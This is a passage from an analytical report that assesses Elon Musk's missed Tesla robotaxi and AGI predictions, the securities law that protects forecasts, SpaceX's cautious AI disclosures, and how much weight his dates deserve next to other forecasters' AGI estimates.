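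The federal figure may make the software look safer than it is, because Tesla probably drove most of those 800,000 miles with a monitor in the car, who may have prevented other crashes. The figure also predates most of the driverless miles, so it cannot give a crash rate for the current service. NHTSA is also examining reports that robotaxis drove too fast near schools. None of those incidents led to a collision, so a count of injuries would not include them.

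### The predictions made since the launch

Tesla's executives made some of the forecasts below, but Musk made the two boldest, both in July 2025. The last column shows where each forecast stood on 3 December 2026.

| Date | What Musk or Tesla predicted | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| July 2025 | Unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, in some areas | End of 2025 | Missed; Tesla now expects it in the second quarter of 2027 |
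| October 2025 | Service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Missed: 2 at the deadline |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Missed: first unsupervised rides about three weeks late |
| January 2026 | Seven more metropolitan areas | End of June 2026 | Partly met: 2 on time and 3 in July |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous service in dozens of US cities | End of 2026 | Very unlikely: 8 cities so far |
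| October 2026 | Cybercab service in Dallas | November 2026 | Met |
| October 2026 | Cybercabs for customers | End of 2026 | Sales to selected customers began in November |

The first forecast missed by a wide margin. Electrek found in late October 2025 that Tesla's Austin service covered about the same area as three months earlier. Around the end of the year, the service was still limited to Austin and the Bay Area, with monitors, according to Rallies' *Tesla Q3 EPS Tops Estimates, Insiders Sell $53.5M, Robotaxi Rollout Delayed*. By July 2026 it had reached seven metropolitan areas, but even if it had covered all of them completely, it would have been available to only about one in nine Americans.

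In October 2025 Tesla lowered its target to eight to ten areas, CBT News reported. It had ten weeks to add at least six and added none. If the eight cities Infobae counted are separate metropolitan areas, Tesla reached the lower end of that target about eleven months late. Musk's October forecast for removing the monitors in Austin, reported in investingLive's *Tesla shares drop 5.6% after earnings*, was off by only about three weeks. He deserves credit for that because it was the hardest step technically, although the first driverless fleet was small.

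Of the seven areas named in the January 2026 forecast, Dallas and Houston opened on time. Miami, Orlando and Tampa opened in July, at first only in quieter areas outside the city centres. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed Phoenix and Las Vegas as "Preparations Underway", and neither was among the eight cities in December.

Tesla owners have waited longest for unsupervised driving. In July 2025 Musk promised investors that customers' cars would drive themselves without supervision in some areas by the end of that year. He later said he expected this in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest. In October 2026 Elluswamy moved the date to the second quarter of 2027 and said customers' cars would drive unsupervised only as part of Tesla's robotaxi network, in the areas where it operates. Tesla has also told customers with its older HW3 computer that their cars will not be able to run the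 unsupervised software, although some paid for Full Self-Driving years ago.

People can already buy a Cybercab, which needs no driver, but the terms are almost the reverse of Musk's 2019 plan, under which owners would earn money from their cars. Infobae reports that buyers pay $299 a month for the software, can use the car only inside the robotaxi areas, and need Tesla's written consent to carry paying passengers, make deliveries or rent it out.

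Elluswamy also said in October that he saw "a clear path" to millions of vehicles in the coming months, but gave no date, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026). At 125,000 a year, Tesla would need eight years to build its first million Cybercabs, so a fleet of millions would have to be mostly customers' cars. Elluswamy acknowledged that the main obstacles were still technical, and expected them to become mostly regulatory in the first half of 2027. This weakens the argument that regulators are to blame for the delays so far.

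### Whether this is what Musk promised

A defender can argue that Musk was right that the technology would work, and that this matters more than his error about the timing. Many experts doubted that cameras alone would be reliable enough, but Tesla's cars now carry passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. After Tesla removed the monitors, the service grew eightfold in a quarter. If it keeps growing at even a fraction of that rate, the years of delay may come to seem unimportant.

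Critics can reply that Tesla has built a Level 4 service, as Waymo had done years earlier, whereas Musk promised one that would use customers' cars, drive anywhere and operate on a huge scale. Tesla has yet to deliver any of these three features, which would set it apart from Waymo.

Which side is right depends on the resolution criterion:

| What would count as fulfilment | When Tesla achieved it |
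|---|---|
| Paying passengers ride with nobody else in the car | January 2026 |
| The public rides in a car without a steering wheel | September 2026 |
| Cars that customers already own drive unsupervised | Not yet |
| Half the US population can use the service | Not yet |
| A million robotaxis are in service | Not yet: about 0.14 percent of that number |
| The car can drive anywhere a person could | Not yet |

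Even the first line counts as unsupervised driving only if Tesla's remote staff are not watching each car. Webtekno reports that they step in only when necessary, which suggests that they are not watching each one.

It is fairest to judge each prediction by its wording, and the results then differ. In October 2024 Musk predicted unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. For a robotaxi service, this came true in Texas about three weeks late and has not yet come true in California. His 2019 prediction of a million robotaxis clearly failed, because counting any driverless Tesla as fulfilment would mean accepting a fleet of one. But it would be just as wrong to hold every forecast to Level 5. By that standard, the October 2024 prediction would still be unfulfilled if Teslas drove themselves on every street in Texas and California but could not handle snowbound roads in Alaska.

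## What Musk and his companies say about missed dates, in public and in legal documents

Musk has admitted for years that he misses dates. In June 2018 he told Tesla's shareholders that he was naturally optimistic about schedules and was trying to estimate them better. At Tesla's Autonomy Day in April 2019 he said he was sometimes late, but added, "I get it done." On an earnings call in July 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD", then predicted that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software would drive better than a human by the end of that year. In his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, he said he tries to set the most aggressive deadline he thinks his engineers have about a 50 percent chance of meeting.

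Natural optimism can explain why Musk sets dates too early, but it doesn't explain why he keeps doing so after missing them. Someone who knows that his projects usually take twice as long as he expects can double his estimates. Musk told shareholders that he was working on his overoptimism about dates, and ten months later he predicted a million robotaxis by the end of 2020.

Tight deadlines may well speed up engineers, because work tends to fill the time available. If a manager expects a program to take 12 months, tells the team 8, and gets it in 11, the deadline has worked, but a customer who planned around the 8 months has been misled. This explains why Musk gives such dates to engineers, but not why he gives them to investors. If his deadlines really had a 50 percent chance of being met, he would meet about half of them, yet he fully met none of his sixteen main self-driving predictions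 from 2014 to 2024. The explanation fits his AGI forecasts even less well, because his deadlines do not hurry engineers at Anthropic or Google.

His claim that he delivers in the end has better support. SpaceX landed an orbital-class booster in 2015, flew one again in 2017 and carried astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020, all firsts for a private company. Tesla's robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. But this record mostly shows that Musk is good at choosing goals that turn out to be possible, and it is little help in judging when he will reach them.

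### Optimism or salesmanship

Musk's critics think his dates serve to support share prices and raise money. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) argues that he tends to make grand announcements around the time his companies seek capital. Musk announced Terafab, a planned chip factory, in March 2026. Intel joined in April, and in May SpaceX published its plans for a share sale. In an earlier example, Musk predicted a million robotaxis at Autonomy Day, and ten days later Tesla announced it would raise about $2 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds.

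The timing suggests a link between Musk's announcements and share sales, but he makes so many announcements that some would precede a sale by chance. He named Macrohard almost ten months before SpaceX listed its shares. A proper test would compare how often he gives optimistic dates in the weeks before his companies raise money and at other times.

Musk's pay gives him a reason to meet operational goals as well as to want a high share price. SpaceX has granted him about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but has yet to earn. To earn 302 million of these, the company must reach a series of market values and complete data centres beyond Earth that supply 100 terawatts of computing a year. The other billion require higher market values and a colony of at least a million people on Mars. Hype alone would not earn him these shares, although it could raise the value of those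 he already owns.

Private records would be the best evidence of his motives. If Musk gave the same dates to people he had no reason to impress, he probably believed them. If his engineers had told him beforehand that a date was impossible, the critics would have a much stronger case. What is known so far points both ways:

- He reportedly told xAI's staff that AGI might come in 2026, shortly before he said so in public. This suggests that he believed it, although a chief executive also has reasons to inspire his staff.
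- Days after xAI claimed that Grok 4.6 matched its rivals, he reportedly told Cursor's staff in private that the AI unit was behind.
- In November he admitted as much about Grok 4.8 in public, which can't have helped the share price.

Sincere optimism and self-interest can also reinforce each other. If investors reward early dates and punish missed ones only mildly, even a sincere optimist has little reason to correct himself. Both motives lead to dates that are too early, which matters more than the motive to someone deciding whether to believe a date.

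### Why a missed prediction is rarely fraud

Under the main US rule against securities fraud, investors who sue must show that a statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it, that it mattered to investors, and that it caused them a loss. They must also show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A claim based on a wrong forecast can easily fail this test, because the forecast may have been a reasonable or at least honest guess.

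In 1995 Congress gave companies further protection, a "safe harbour" for forward-looking statements, which include forecasts and plans. The safe harbour applies to private lawsuits against companies that are already listed. A company is protected if it identifies a statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, it is protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. This is why companies begin their earnings calls by reading a warning about forward-looking statements.

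Musk forecast that Digital Optimus would be ready around September 2026. An investor who bought Tesla shares because of that date would have a weak case, since Musk could say that he believed it. The case would be much stronger if an engineer had written to him the day before the forecast to say that the system could not be ready until 2028, and he had agreed. If Musk had instead claimed that the system was already working in a hundred offices, the safe harbour would not protect the claim, because it would be a statement about the present.

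Musk's most expensive post, from August 2018, was of this last kind. He wrote that he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share and added, "Funding secured." The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share markets, sued him for fraud. He and Tesla settled for $20 million each without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023 a jury cleared him in a lawsuit that investors had brought over the same post.

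The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings. Buyers can also sue over a false statement of fact in a registration statement, which a company must file before selling shares to the public, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. SpaceX therefore had to be more careful in its 2026 filing than Musk has to be on a podcast. Even in a registration statement, opinions carry less legal risk than statements of fact, which helps explain why so many of the boldest sentences in these documents begin with "We believe". The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it proves wrong, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis.

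SpaceX has also made itself unusually hard to sue. According to SpaceX, its bylaws ban class actions, in which many investors share the cost of one case, and require shareholders to give up their right to a jury. An investor who lost $5,000 would have to sue alone, which would probably cost more than the loss. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must together hold 3 percent of its shares, worth roughly $50 billion at the offering price. SpaceX concedes that courts may refuse to enforce some of these rules.

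### The lawsuits over self-driving

Two groups have sued over Tesla's self-driving deadlines and related claims, and the buyers of the software have got further than the shareholders.

Tesla shareholders filed a class action in February 2023, alleging that Tesla and Musk had exaggerated how safe and capable the company's driving software was. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in September 2024 but let the shareholders amend it. She held that they had not adequately shown fraud, in part because many of the statements were about the future.

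The other case began in September 2022, when car owners sued Tesla over what they had paid for self-driving features. Tesla's lawyers answered, "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud." That is a reasonable legal argument, but Musk had promised a coast-to-coast drive within 14 months and robotaxis by the following year, and few customers would have understood those as long-term aspirations. Musk did call the coast-to-coast drive a "goal", which slightly supports Tesla's argument.

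In May 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the owners' main claims. In August 2025 she allowed certain California owners to sue as a class over whether the cars lacked the sensors needed for a high level of automation and whether Tesla had failed to demonstrate a long autonomous drive. She did not rule on whether the claims were true.

The owners have an advantage because part of their complaint concerns a statement about existing cars rather than a prediction. In October 2016 Tesla announced that its new cars already had the hardware for full self-driving. A court can check that claim against the cars without working out what Musk expected. The securities safe harbour also does not apply to consumer claims about a product. Tesla's later admission that even its newer HW3 computer cannot run the unsupervised software makes the 2016 statement harder to defend.

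### What SpaceX told investors about AI

SpaceX made its registration statement public on 20 May 2026 and amended it on 1 June. The company was about to ask the public for $75 billion, so it had a strong reason to make its AI business sound promising, but false statements could have been costly. Reuters had already seen an excerpt in April, and Wang (2026), in *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*, found the excerpt far more cautious than Musk's recent public remarks.

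The table compares his claims with the company's own text in the amended version.

| Subject | Musk in public | SpaceX in its filing |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard | "A purely AI software company"; the joint version with Tesla ready around September 2026 | "In the very early stages", with major terms still to be agreed with Tesla |
| Grok 5 | Release by the end of March 2026; a 10 percent chance of AGI | Still in training on 1 June |
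| AGI | In 2026 | No forecast in the summary or the risk factors |
| Pace of progress | AI improves about tenfold a year for the foreseeable future | Uncertain how long more computing power will keep improving models |
| Competitors | Grok 5 will be the smartest AI on every measure | Some AI competitors have greater financial and technical resources |
| AI data centres in orbit | The cheapest place for AI within two to three years | Cheaper than those on Earth "eventually"; may never be commercially viable |

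The contrast is sharpest for Macrohard. Almost three months after Musk announced the joint project, SpaceX and Tesla had not settled its financial terms, who would own the intellectual property or how long they would work together. Electrek adds that SpaceX did not make clear whether Macrohard was a SpaceX product, a Tesla product or a joint venture. The engineering may still have been on schedule, because Musk runs both companies and their engineers could start work before the contract was settled. But Tesla and SpaceX have different shareholders, and it would be awkward to sell a product before deciding who owns it.

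Electrek also reports that SpaceX warned investors that Macrohard and Terafab might never materialise, but the sentence it quotes, about meeting goals "within the expected timeframes, or at all", refers only to Terafab. SpaceX said that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in that project. SpaceX also gives a broader warning that its "human augmentation systems" may not become commercially viable. This probably applies to Macrohard, because SpaceX describes Macrohard as "augmenting human operation of computers" and lists "digital human augmentation" among its plans for AI.

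SpaceX did, however, repeat Musk's goal for Macrohard in a legal document. The document's glossary describes a platform meant to "create a fully AI-operated software company", and its summary says that Macrohard could fundamentally change how companies work. Neither passage includes a date, although Musk had given a schedule in March.

SpaceX told investors in the summary of one document that computing power is "directly correlated with the quality of intelligence" for complex reasoning and work by agents. In the same document's risk factors, it acknowledged that this relationship may not last and called the commercial value of the most advanced models "largely unproven". The risk factors undermine Musk's main argument for his AGI dates, which assumes that more hardware will keep producing smarter AI.

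SpaceX said it had outperformed some competitors in rockets and satellite internet, but did not say the same about AI in that passage. It admitted that it had fewer AI customers than certain rivals and that downloads of the Grok app had fallen at times, but it still called Grok one of the world's most advanced models.

Other claims in the document are as bold as those Musk makes on stage. SpaceX estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, including $26.5 trillion for AI. The AI figure is more than 8,000 times the $3.2 billion in revenue from its AI business in 2025, when that business had an operating loss of $6.4 billion. Elsewhere in the document, SpaceX warned that its market estimates might be wrong.

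### How to read a cautious document

The risk factors are a poor guide to what SpaceX expects. As Wang explains, the law requires them, and they protect the company from later lawsuits. Lawyers therefore include almost anything that could go wrong. SpaceX also warns about solar flares, hurricanes and attacks on its satellites, but these warnings don't show that it expects such events to ruin the business. The statement that its products may take longer than planned could appear in almost any technology company's filing, so it reveals little about Macrohard in particular.

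Statements about what has already happened deserve more weight than warnings about what might happen. "We may not reach an agreement with Tesla" would be a routine warning, but "we have not finalised the financial terms" is a fact that SpaceX had no commercial reason to invent. The admissions about customers and downloads also describe things that have already happened. Companies have a legal reason to disclose such facts too. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that describing a risk as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already come true.

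The difference between Musk's public dates and his company's filing is therefore some evidence that he doubts those dates, but it is weaker than it first looks. Musk may sincerely expect Macrohard soon while his lawyers refuse to put a date in a document that could get the company sued. The difference does at least show that SpaceX was unwilling to accept legal responsibility for his schedule.

SpaceX did give investors some dates. It expected its Starship rocket to start delivering payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026, and said it might begin launching AI satellites as early as 2028. Because SpaceX gave dates for such difficult projects, the lack of one for Macrohard in the summary is more significant than it would be in a document with no dates. The lack of an AGI date is less significant, because AGI is not a product that SpaceX has to schedule, and another company might build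 it first.

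## How far the record should lower confidence in the AI predictions

Musk's AI forecasts have produced few settled results, because most concern the same event and several deadlines haven't passed. His Tesla forecasts are a much larger sample. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research software to investors, collected 151 that he made between February 2019 and May 2026 and checked which came true on time.

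### How often he is on time

Musk made 47 of these predictions by the end of January 2022, and 44 of them have a clear result. Of the other three, two have deadlines around 2030, and the third, about weekly output of the Model Y, is impossible to check because Tesla published only a combined figure for two models.

| Subject | Came true on time | Predictions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and robotaxis | 1 | 11 | 9% |
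| Everything else at Tesla | 7 | 33 | 21% |
| Total | 8 | 44 | 18% |

His one successful prediction about autonomy was the release date of the Full Self-Driving beta in October 2020. The ten misses were about what the cars would be able to do or when they would work as taxis. Two of his seven other successful predictions were about factory sites, which Tesla only had to choose and announce.

The gap between 9 and 21 percent may be luck. If Musk's true success rate were 21 percent on every subject, he would still have a 29 percent chance of getting at most one of 11 predictions right. That calculation treats the 11 predictions as independent, but they are not, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

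Hudson Labs scored strictly, counting anything that came true late as a miss. It also counted as a miss Musk's prediction that Tesla would comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, when the company delivered 499,550. Counting that prediction, a Model S that arrived ten days late and a Berlin factory that opened less than three months late as successes raises the success rate outside autonomy to 30 percent. The same leniency would not improve the autonomy record, because Tesla missed those predictions by years.

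Counting repeated forecasts separately also lowers Musk's score. He gave three successive dates for one battery event, all too early, and Hudson Labs counted three misses. If such repeats count as one forecast, he had 7 successes out of about 27 forecasts outside autonomy, or 26 percent.

Low marks are normal under strict grading. The programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil, who also relies on exponential trends, an accuracy of 7 percent. But Kurzweil usually looked much further ahead than Musk does, so the two scores do not show who is the better forecaster.

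Musk's predictions are more accurate when they concern something his companies have to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory was producing cars in volume by the end of 2019, as he had predicted, and production of the Model Y began months early. xAI says it built the first stage of its Memphis data centre in 122 days. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years* gives SpaceX's staff most of the credit for the predictions that came true.

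Even this record is uneven. In April 2020 Musk aimed to install 1,000 of Tesla's solar roofs a week by the end of the year, but the best quarter up to early 2023 averaged about 32 a week, according to an outside estimate that Hudson Labs cites. Building quickly is also a different skill from predicting accurately. Building a factory involves known steps that a determined company can speed up, but nobody knows all the steps that lead to AI smarter than any human.

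### How late the late predictions are

A success rate counts a ten-day delay and a ten-year delay as the same failure, but the delay ratio distinguishes between them. The table gives this ratio for nine predictions as of 3 December 2026.

| Prediction | Delay ratio | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Model Y production by summer 2020 | 0.3 | Finished early |
| Berlin factory operating in 2021 | 1.1 | Finished |
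| Grok 3 by the end of 2024 | 1.3 | Finished |
| Cybertruck production by the end of 2021 | 1.9 | Finished |
| Robotaxis by the end of 2020 | 3.6 | Began in limited form |
| Digital Optimus by about September 2026 | At least 1.45 | Open |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | At least 1.5 | Open on the strict reading |
| Grok 5 by the end of 2025 | At least 3.3 | Open |
| Complete autonomy by December 2017 | At least 5.5 | Open |

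The robotaxi figure depends on what counts as a start. Measured from April 2019, the ratio is 3.6 if the service started with the June 2025 launch with safety monitors, and 4 if it started with the first rides without a monitor in January 2026. The million robotaxis Musk promised have already taken at least 4.5 times as long as he said.

The average ratio of the five finished predictions is about 1.6. This understates his delays, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be missing from a list of finished work. Adding the four open predictions at their current minimum values raises the average to 2.2, which is still too low because those four values will keep rising until the predicted events happen. The nine cases are not a random sample of his predictions, so the averages are useful mainly for showing how much leaving out open cases distorts the result.

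### What a near date from Musk tells a listener

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance of AGI next year and then hears Musk predict it. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how often Musk would make the same prediction if AGI were not coming next year.

Suppose Musk always predicts AGI for the following year when it is coming, and also predicts it 90 percent of the time when it is not. If AGI is coming in 100 out of 1,000 such years, he would predict it in all 100 and in 810 of the other 900. He would be right in 100 of his 910 predictions, so a reader who hears one should raise their estimate of the chance of AGI from 10 percent to about 11 percent.

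The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The likelihood ratio is 100 percent divided by 90 percent, or 1.11. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 0.123, which is again a probability of 11 percent.

A more selective forecaster would deserve much more attention. If someone predicts AGI in 60 percent of the years before it arrives, but in only 5 percent of other years, the likelihood ratio is 12. A single prediction from that person should raise the reader's estimate from 10 percent to 57 percent.

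The 90 percent is an assumption, but a plausible one. From late 2018 Musk usually said that self-driving was about a year away, and for years it was not. His AI predictions have varied more. In 2017 he expected human-level AI between 2030 and 2040, and in 2022 he said 2029. The figure therefore fits his statements since March 2024 better than the earlier ones. If it were 60 percent instead, a reader who started at 10 percent would end at 16.

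The estimate does not fall below 10 percent in either case. It could fall only if Musk were less likely to predict AGI when it was coming than when it was not, and there is no reason to think so. His repeated predictions are therefore not evidence that AGI is far away, and it makes more sense to ignore his date and use the other evidence.

Repetition should not change the estimate much, because when Musk makes the same prediction on a podcast, at Davos and on X, he is mostly reporting one opinion. Five independent predictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.11, would have a combined ratio of about 1.7 and raise the estimate from 10 percent to 16.

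Traders have sometimes given his dates more weight than this. In 2024 he said that Tesla would launch new models in early 2025, "if not late this year". On the prediction market Kalshi, the chance of the earlier date rose from 16 to 32 percent and the chance of the later date rose from 34 to 46 percent. Those changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.5 and 1.7. Other news in Tesla's results also moved the market, so his words may not explain the whole increase. Traders also had reason to give this prediction more weight, since Tesla largely controls when it launches a car.

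Musk may know things about AI that outsiders don't, but that knowledge helps a listener only if it changes what he says. His admission in November that Grok 4.8 trailed Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore useful, but his forecast that Grok 5 would soon overtake it is not, because he has made confident predictions about Grok whether or not the next model turned out well.

### Where the AGI date is heading

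In April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Almost 29 months passed between the two statements, but the predicted date moved by 24 months, so the wait shrank only from about 21 months to 16.

At that rate, the predicted date slips five months for every six that pass, so it gets only one month closer every six months. The last 16 months would take 96 months, and the predicted date would arrive in August 2034.

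This is a poor forecast. Any two points lie on a straight line, so they can't show whether the slippage is steady. Small changes in the dates also shift the result by years. The calculation would give 2031 if Musk had named the end of October 2027 in his August post, and 2042 if he had named the end of February 2028.

The two statements also make different claims, and doing everything digital at a superhuman level is arguably the harder of the two. At Davos in January 2026, Musk repeated the first claim, predicting that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year. His date for that claim had moved back 12 months over a period of 21 months. If it keeps slipping at that rate, it would be reached in early 2028.

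In April 2024, Musk predicted AGI by April 2026 at the latest. In September 2026, he predicted that AI would outperform people in all fields by the end of 2028 at the latest. His outer limit moved almost 33 months later in less than 30 months, so at that rate it would never be reached.

In April 2024, Musk predicted that AI would overtake humanity as a whole in about five years, and in July 2026 he still put it about five years away. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) presented the July forecast to small British firms that were deciding whether to adopt AI now. A firm that had planned around the 2024 forecast would have seen almost half of the five years pass without the predicted date getting any closer.

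### What other forecasters expect

A reader who ignores Musk's dates needs other estimates, and the available ones are decades apart, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, asks them when someone will publicly announce the first general AI system. Its definition, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, requires a single system that can pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the system and with people, and try to tell them apart. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, given suitable robotic hardware. Musk's forecast about digital work includes no physical task, but it requires superhuman ability, which the Metaculus definition does not.

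In August 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032. By March 2026 it was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, and in July it was October 2032, according to Metaculus' own list of questions. The median has barely moved, but all three figures predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In August 2025 the forecasters also gave a 25 percent chance that the system would exist by late November 2027, so Musk's latest date was early by their standards but not absurd.

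In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Under its demanding definition of AGI, AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

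The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects much faster change but asks a narrower question, which is when an "Automated Coder" will exist. That point is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained why Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. He now estimated that the time horizons measured by METR were doubling about every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years of human work to one.

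An Automated Coder would be a large step towards the original plan for Macrohard, but it would not have to sell software, write a good novel or do anything else outside programming. A company could also meet the definition while keeping all its engineers, because the definition requires only that it would give them up before it gave up the AI.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier still and admitted that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and to forecast the date when that speedup reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. The extrapolation repeatedly doubles the gain over working without AI. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is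 0.5, and doubling it repeatedly makes them 2, then 3, then 5 times as fast.

In November, after METR researchers reported on AI progress inside Anthropic, the project moved its dates again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, disagrees with the project's view that AI able to automate AI research completely is more likely than not in 2027. He puts the chance somewhat under 50 percent, but still sees a substantial chance that AI in 2027 will be able to do this "or even do all digital tasks", which is close to what Musk predicted in August. He adds that readers should be prepared for neither to happen, since a deliberate slowdown by governments or companies could delay both.

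The best reason to expect slower progress is that benchmarks like METR's favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier, as Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the tasks that AI completes are far shorter than the benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

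Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He and METR's researchers therefore studied mostly different companies, and both could be right if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals. The dispute matters because the project's forecasts started from METR's measurements.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What AI must do | Predicted date |
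|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | August 2026 | Anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Be worth more to an AI company than all its software engineers | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a model car, among other tasks | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047, if before 2100 |
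| AI experts | April to May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

Reasonable readers could put the chance that Musk's August forecast comes true on time anywhere from about 5 percent to about 40 percent, depending on which other forecasters they trust. With a likelihood ratio of 1.11, Musk's own statement would raise the lower figure to 5.5 percent and the higher one to 43 percent. His statement therefore changes the estimate by at most three percentage points, compared with 35 for the choice between other forecasters.

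### Is driving the right comparison?

Tesla's record may be a poor basis for judging Musk's forecasts about AI. A self-driving car that makes one bad mistake can kill someone, whereas a person can often check an AI's report or program and ask for another. Cars also need permission to drive on public roads. And only Tesla could fulfil Musk's promises about Teslas, while any laboratory could fulfil his forecast of AGI.

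The last of these differences is important. If four laboratories each had an independent 20 percent chance of reaching a goal by a certain date, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 59 percent. Real laboratories use similar methods and chips, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and the true figure would be lower, though still higher than the chance for any one of them.

But Musk's record outside driving is not good either. His success rate on Tesla's other business was 21 percent. Because there are so few cases, a standard correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group, which keeps small samples from giving extreme answers. The corrected rates are 15 percent for autonomy and 23 percent for everything else, so excluding driving improves the base rate by only eight points. His AI forecasts have not done better so far, since none of those for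 2025 came true on time.

Driving also resembles an AI agent's work more than the objection implies. Both require software to handle rare situations as well as common ones, and an agent's mistakes, such as a wrong payment or a leaked password, can also be hard to undo. Yann LeCun treats driving itself as a test of intelligence. In his November reply to Musk, reported by El Cronista, he pointed out that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice.

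Sorting Musk's predictions by type would be more useful than sorting them by subject. For both Tesla's software and Grok, he has predicted release dates more accurately than dates for new abilities. His AGI dates are all forecasts of a new ability, as are 10 of the 11 autonomy forecasts, and he missed all 10 of those.

### Have the experts been too slow?

The forecasters one might rely on instead of Musk have also been wrong, but mostly by underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. So did Todd himself, although critics had accused him of believing the industry's hype in his March 2025 article.

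The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own panel, saying that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came after both assessments.

This is a good reason to doubt the dates around 2050, but a much weaker reason to accept Musk's. If one forecaster says 2050 and another says 2027, evidence against the first date does not rule out the years in between. It is sensible to move the experts' dates earlier and give more weight to the forecasters who came closer.

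The way a forecast changes can help readers judge it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues publish their reasons for each change, and had told readers to expect changes in both directions. Musk's dates for AI smarter than any human moved earlier between 2022 and 2024 but have mostly moved later since, and he hasn't explained why. Readers who can guess the direction of a forecaster's next change can adjust the current date themselves.

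### Do the heads of other laboratories agree with him?

Other heads of AI companies besides Musk have also named early dates for AGI. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among well-informed people normally is, because they read the same research, buy the same chips and raise money from many of the same investors. Suppose each of four leaders would certainly predict AGI if it were coming, and would predict it 90 percent of the time if it were not. Hearing all four predict it would raise a 10 percent estimate to about 15 percent if they spoke independently, but only to about 11 percent if they were all repeating the same view.

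Their agreement is also less complete than it looks. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026) set Musk's August prediction beside one from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, who expects AI to take over people's remaining work in 10 to 20 years. AI would be able to do that work before taking it over, but Chen still expects much slower progress than Musk does.

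Other AI leaders have missed dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

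Todd's comparison is more favorable. He found that the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to assume that anything promised within six months would take between six and 18 months, a delay ratio of between 1 and 3.

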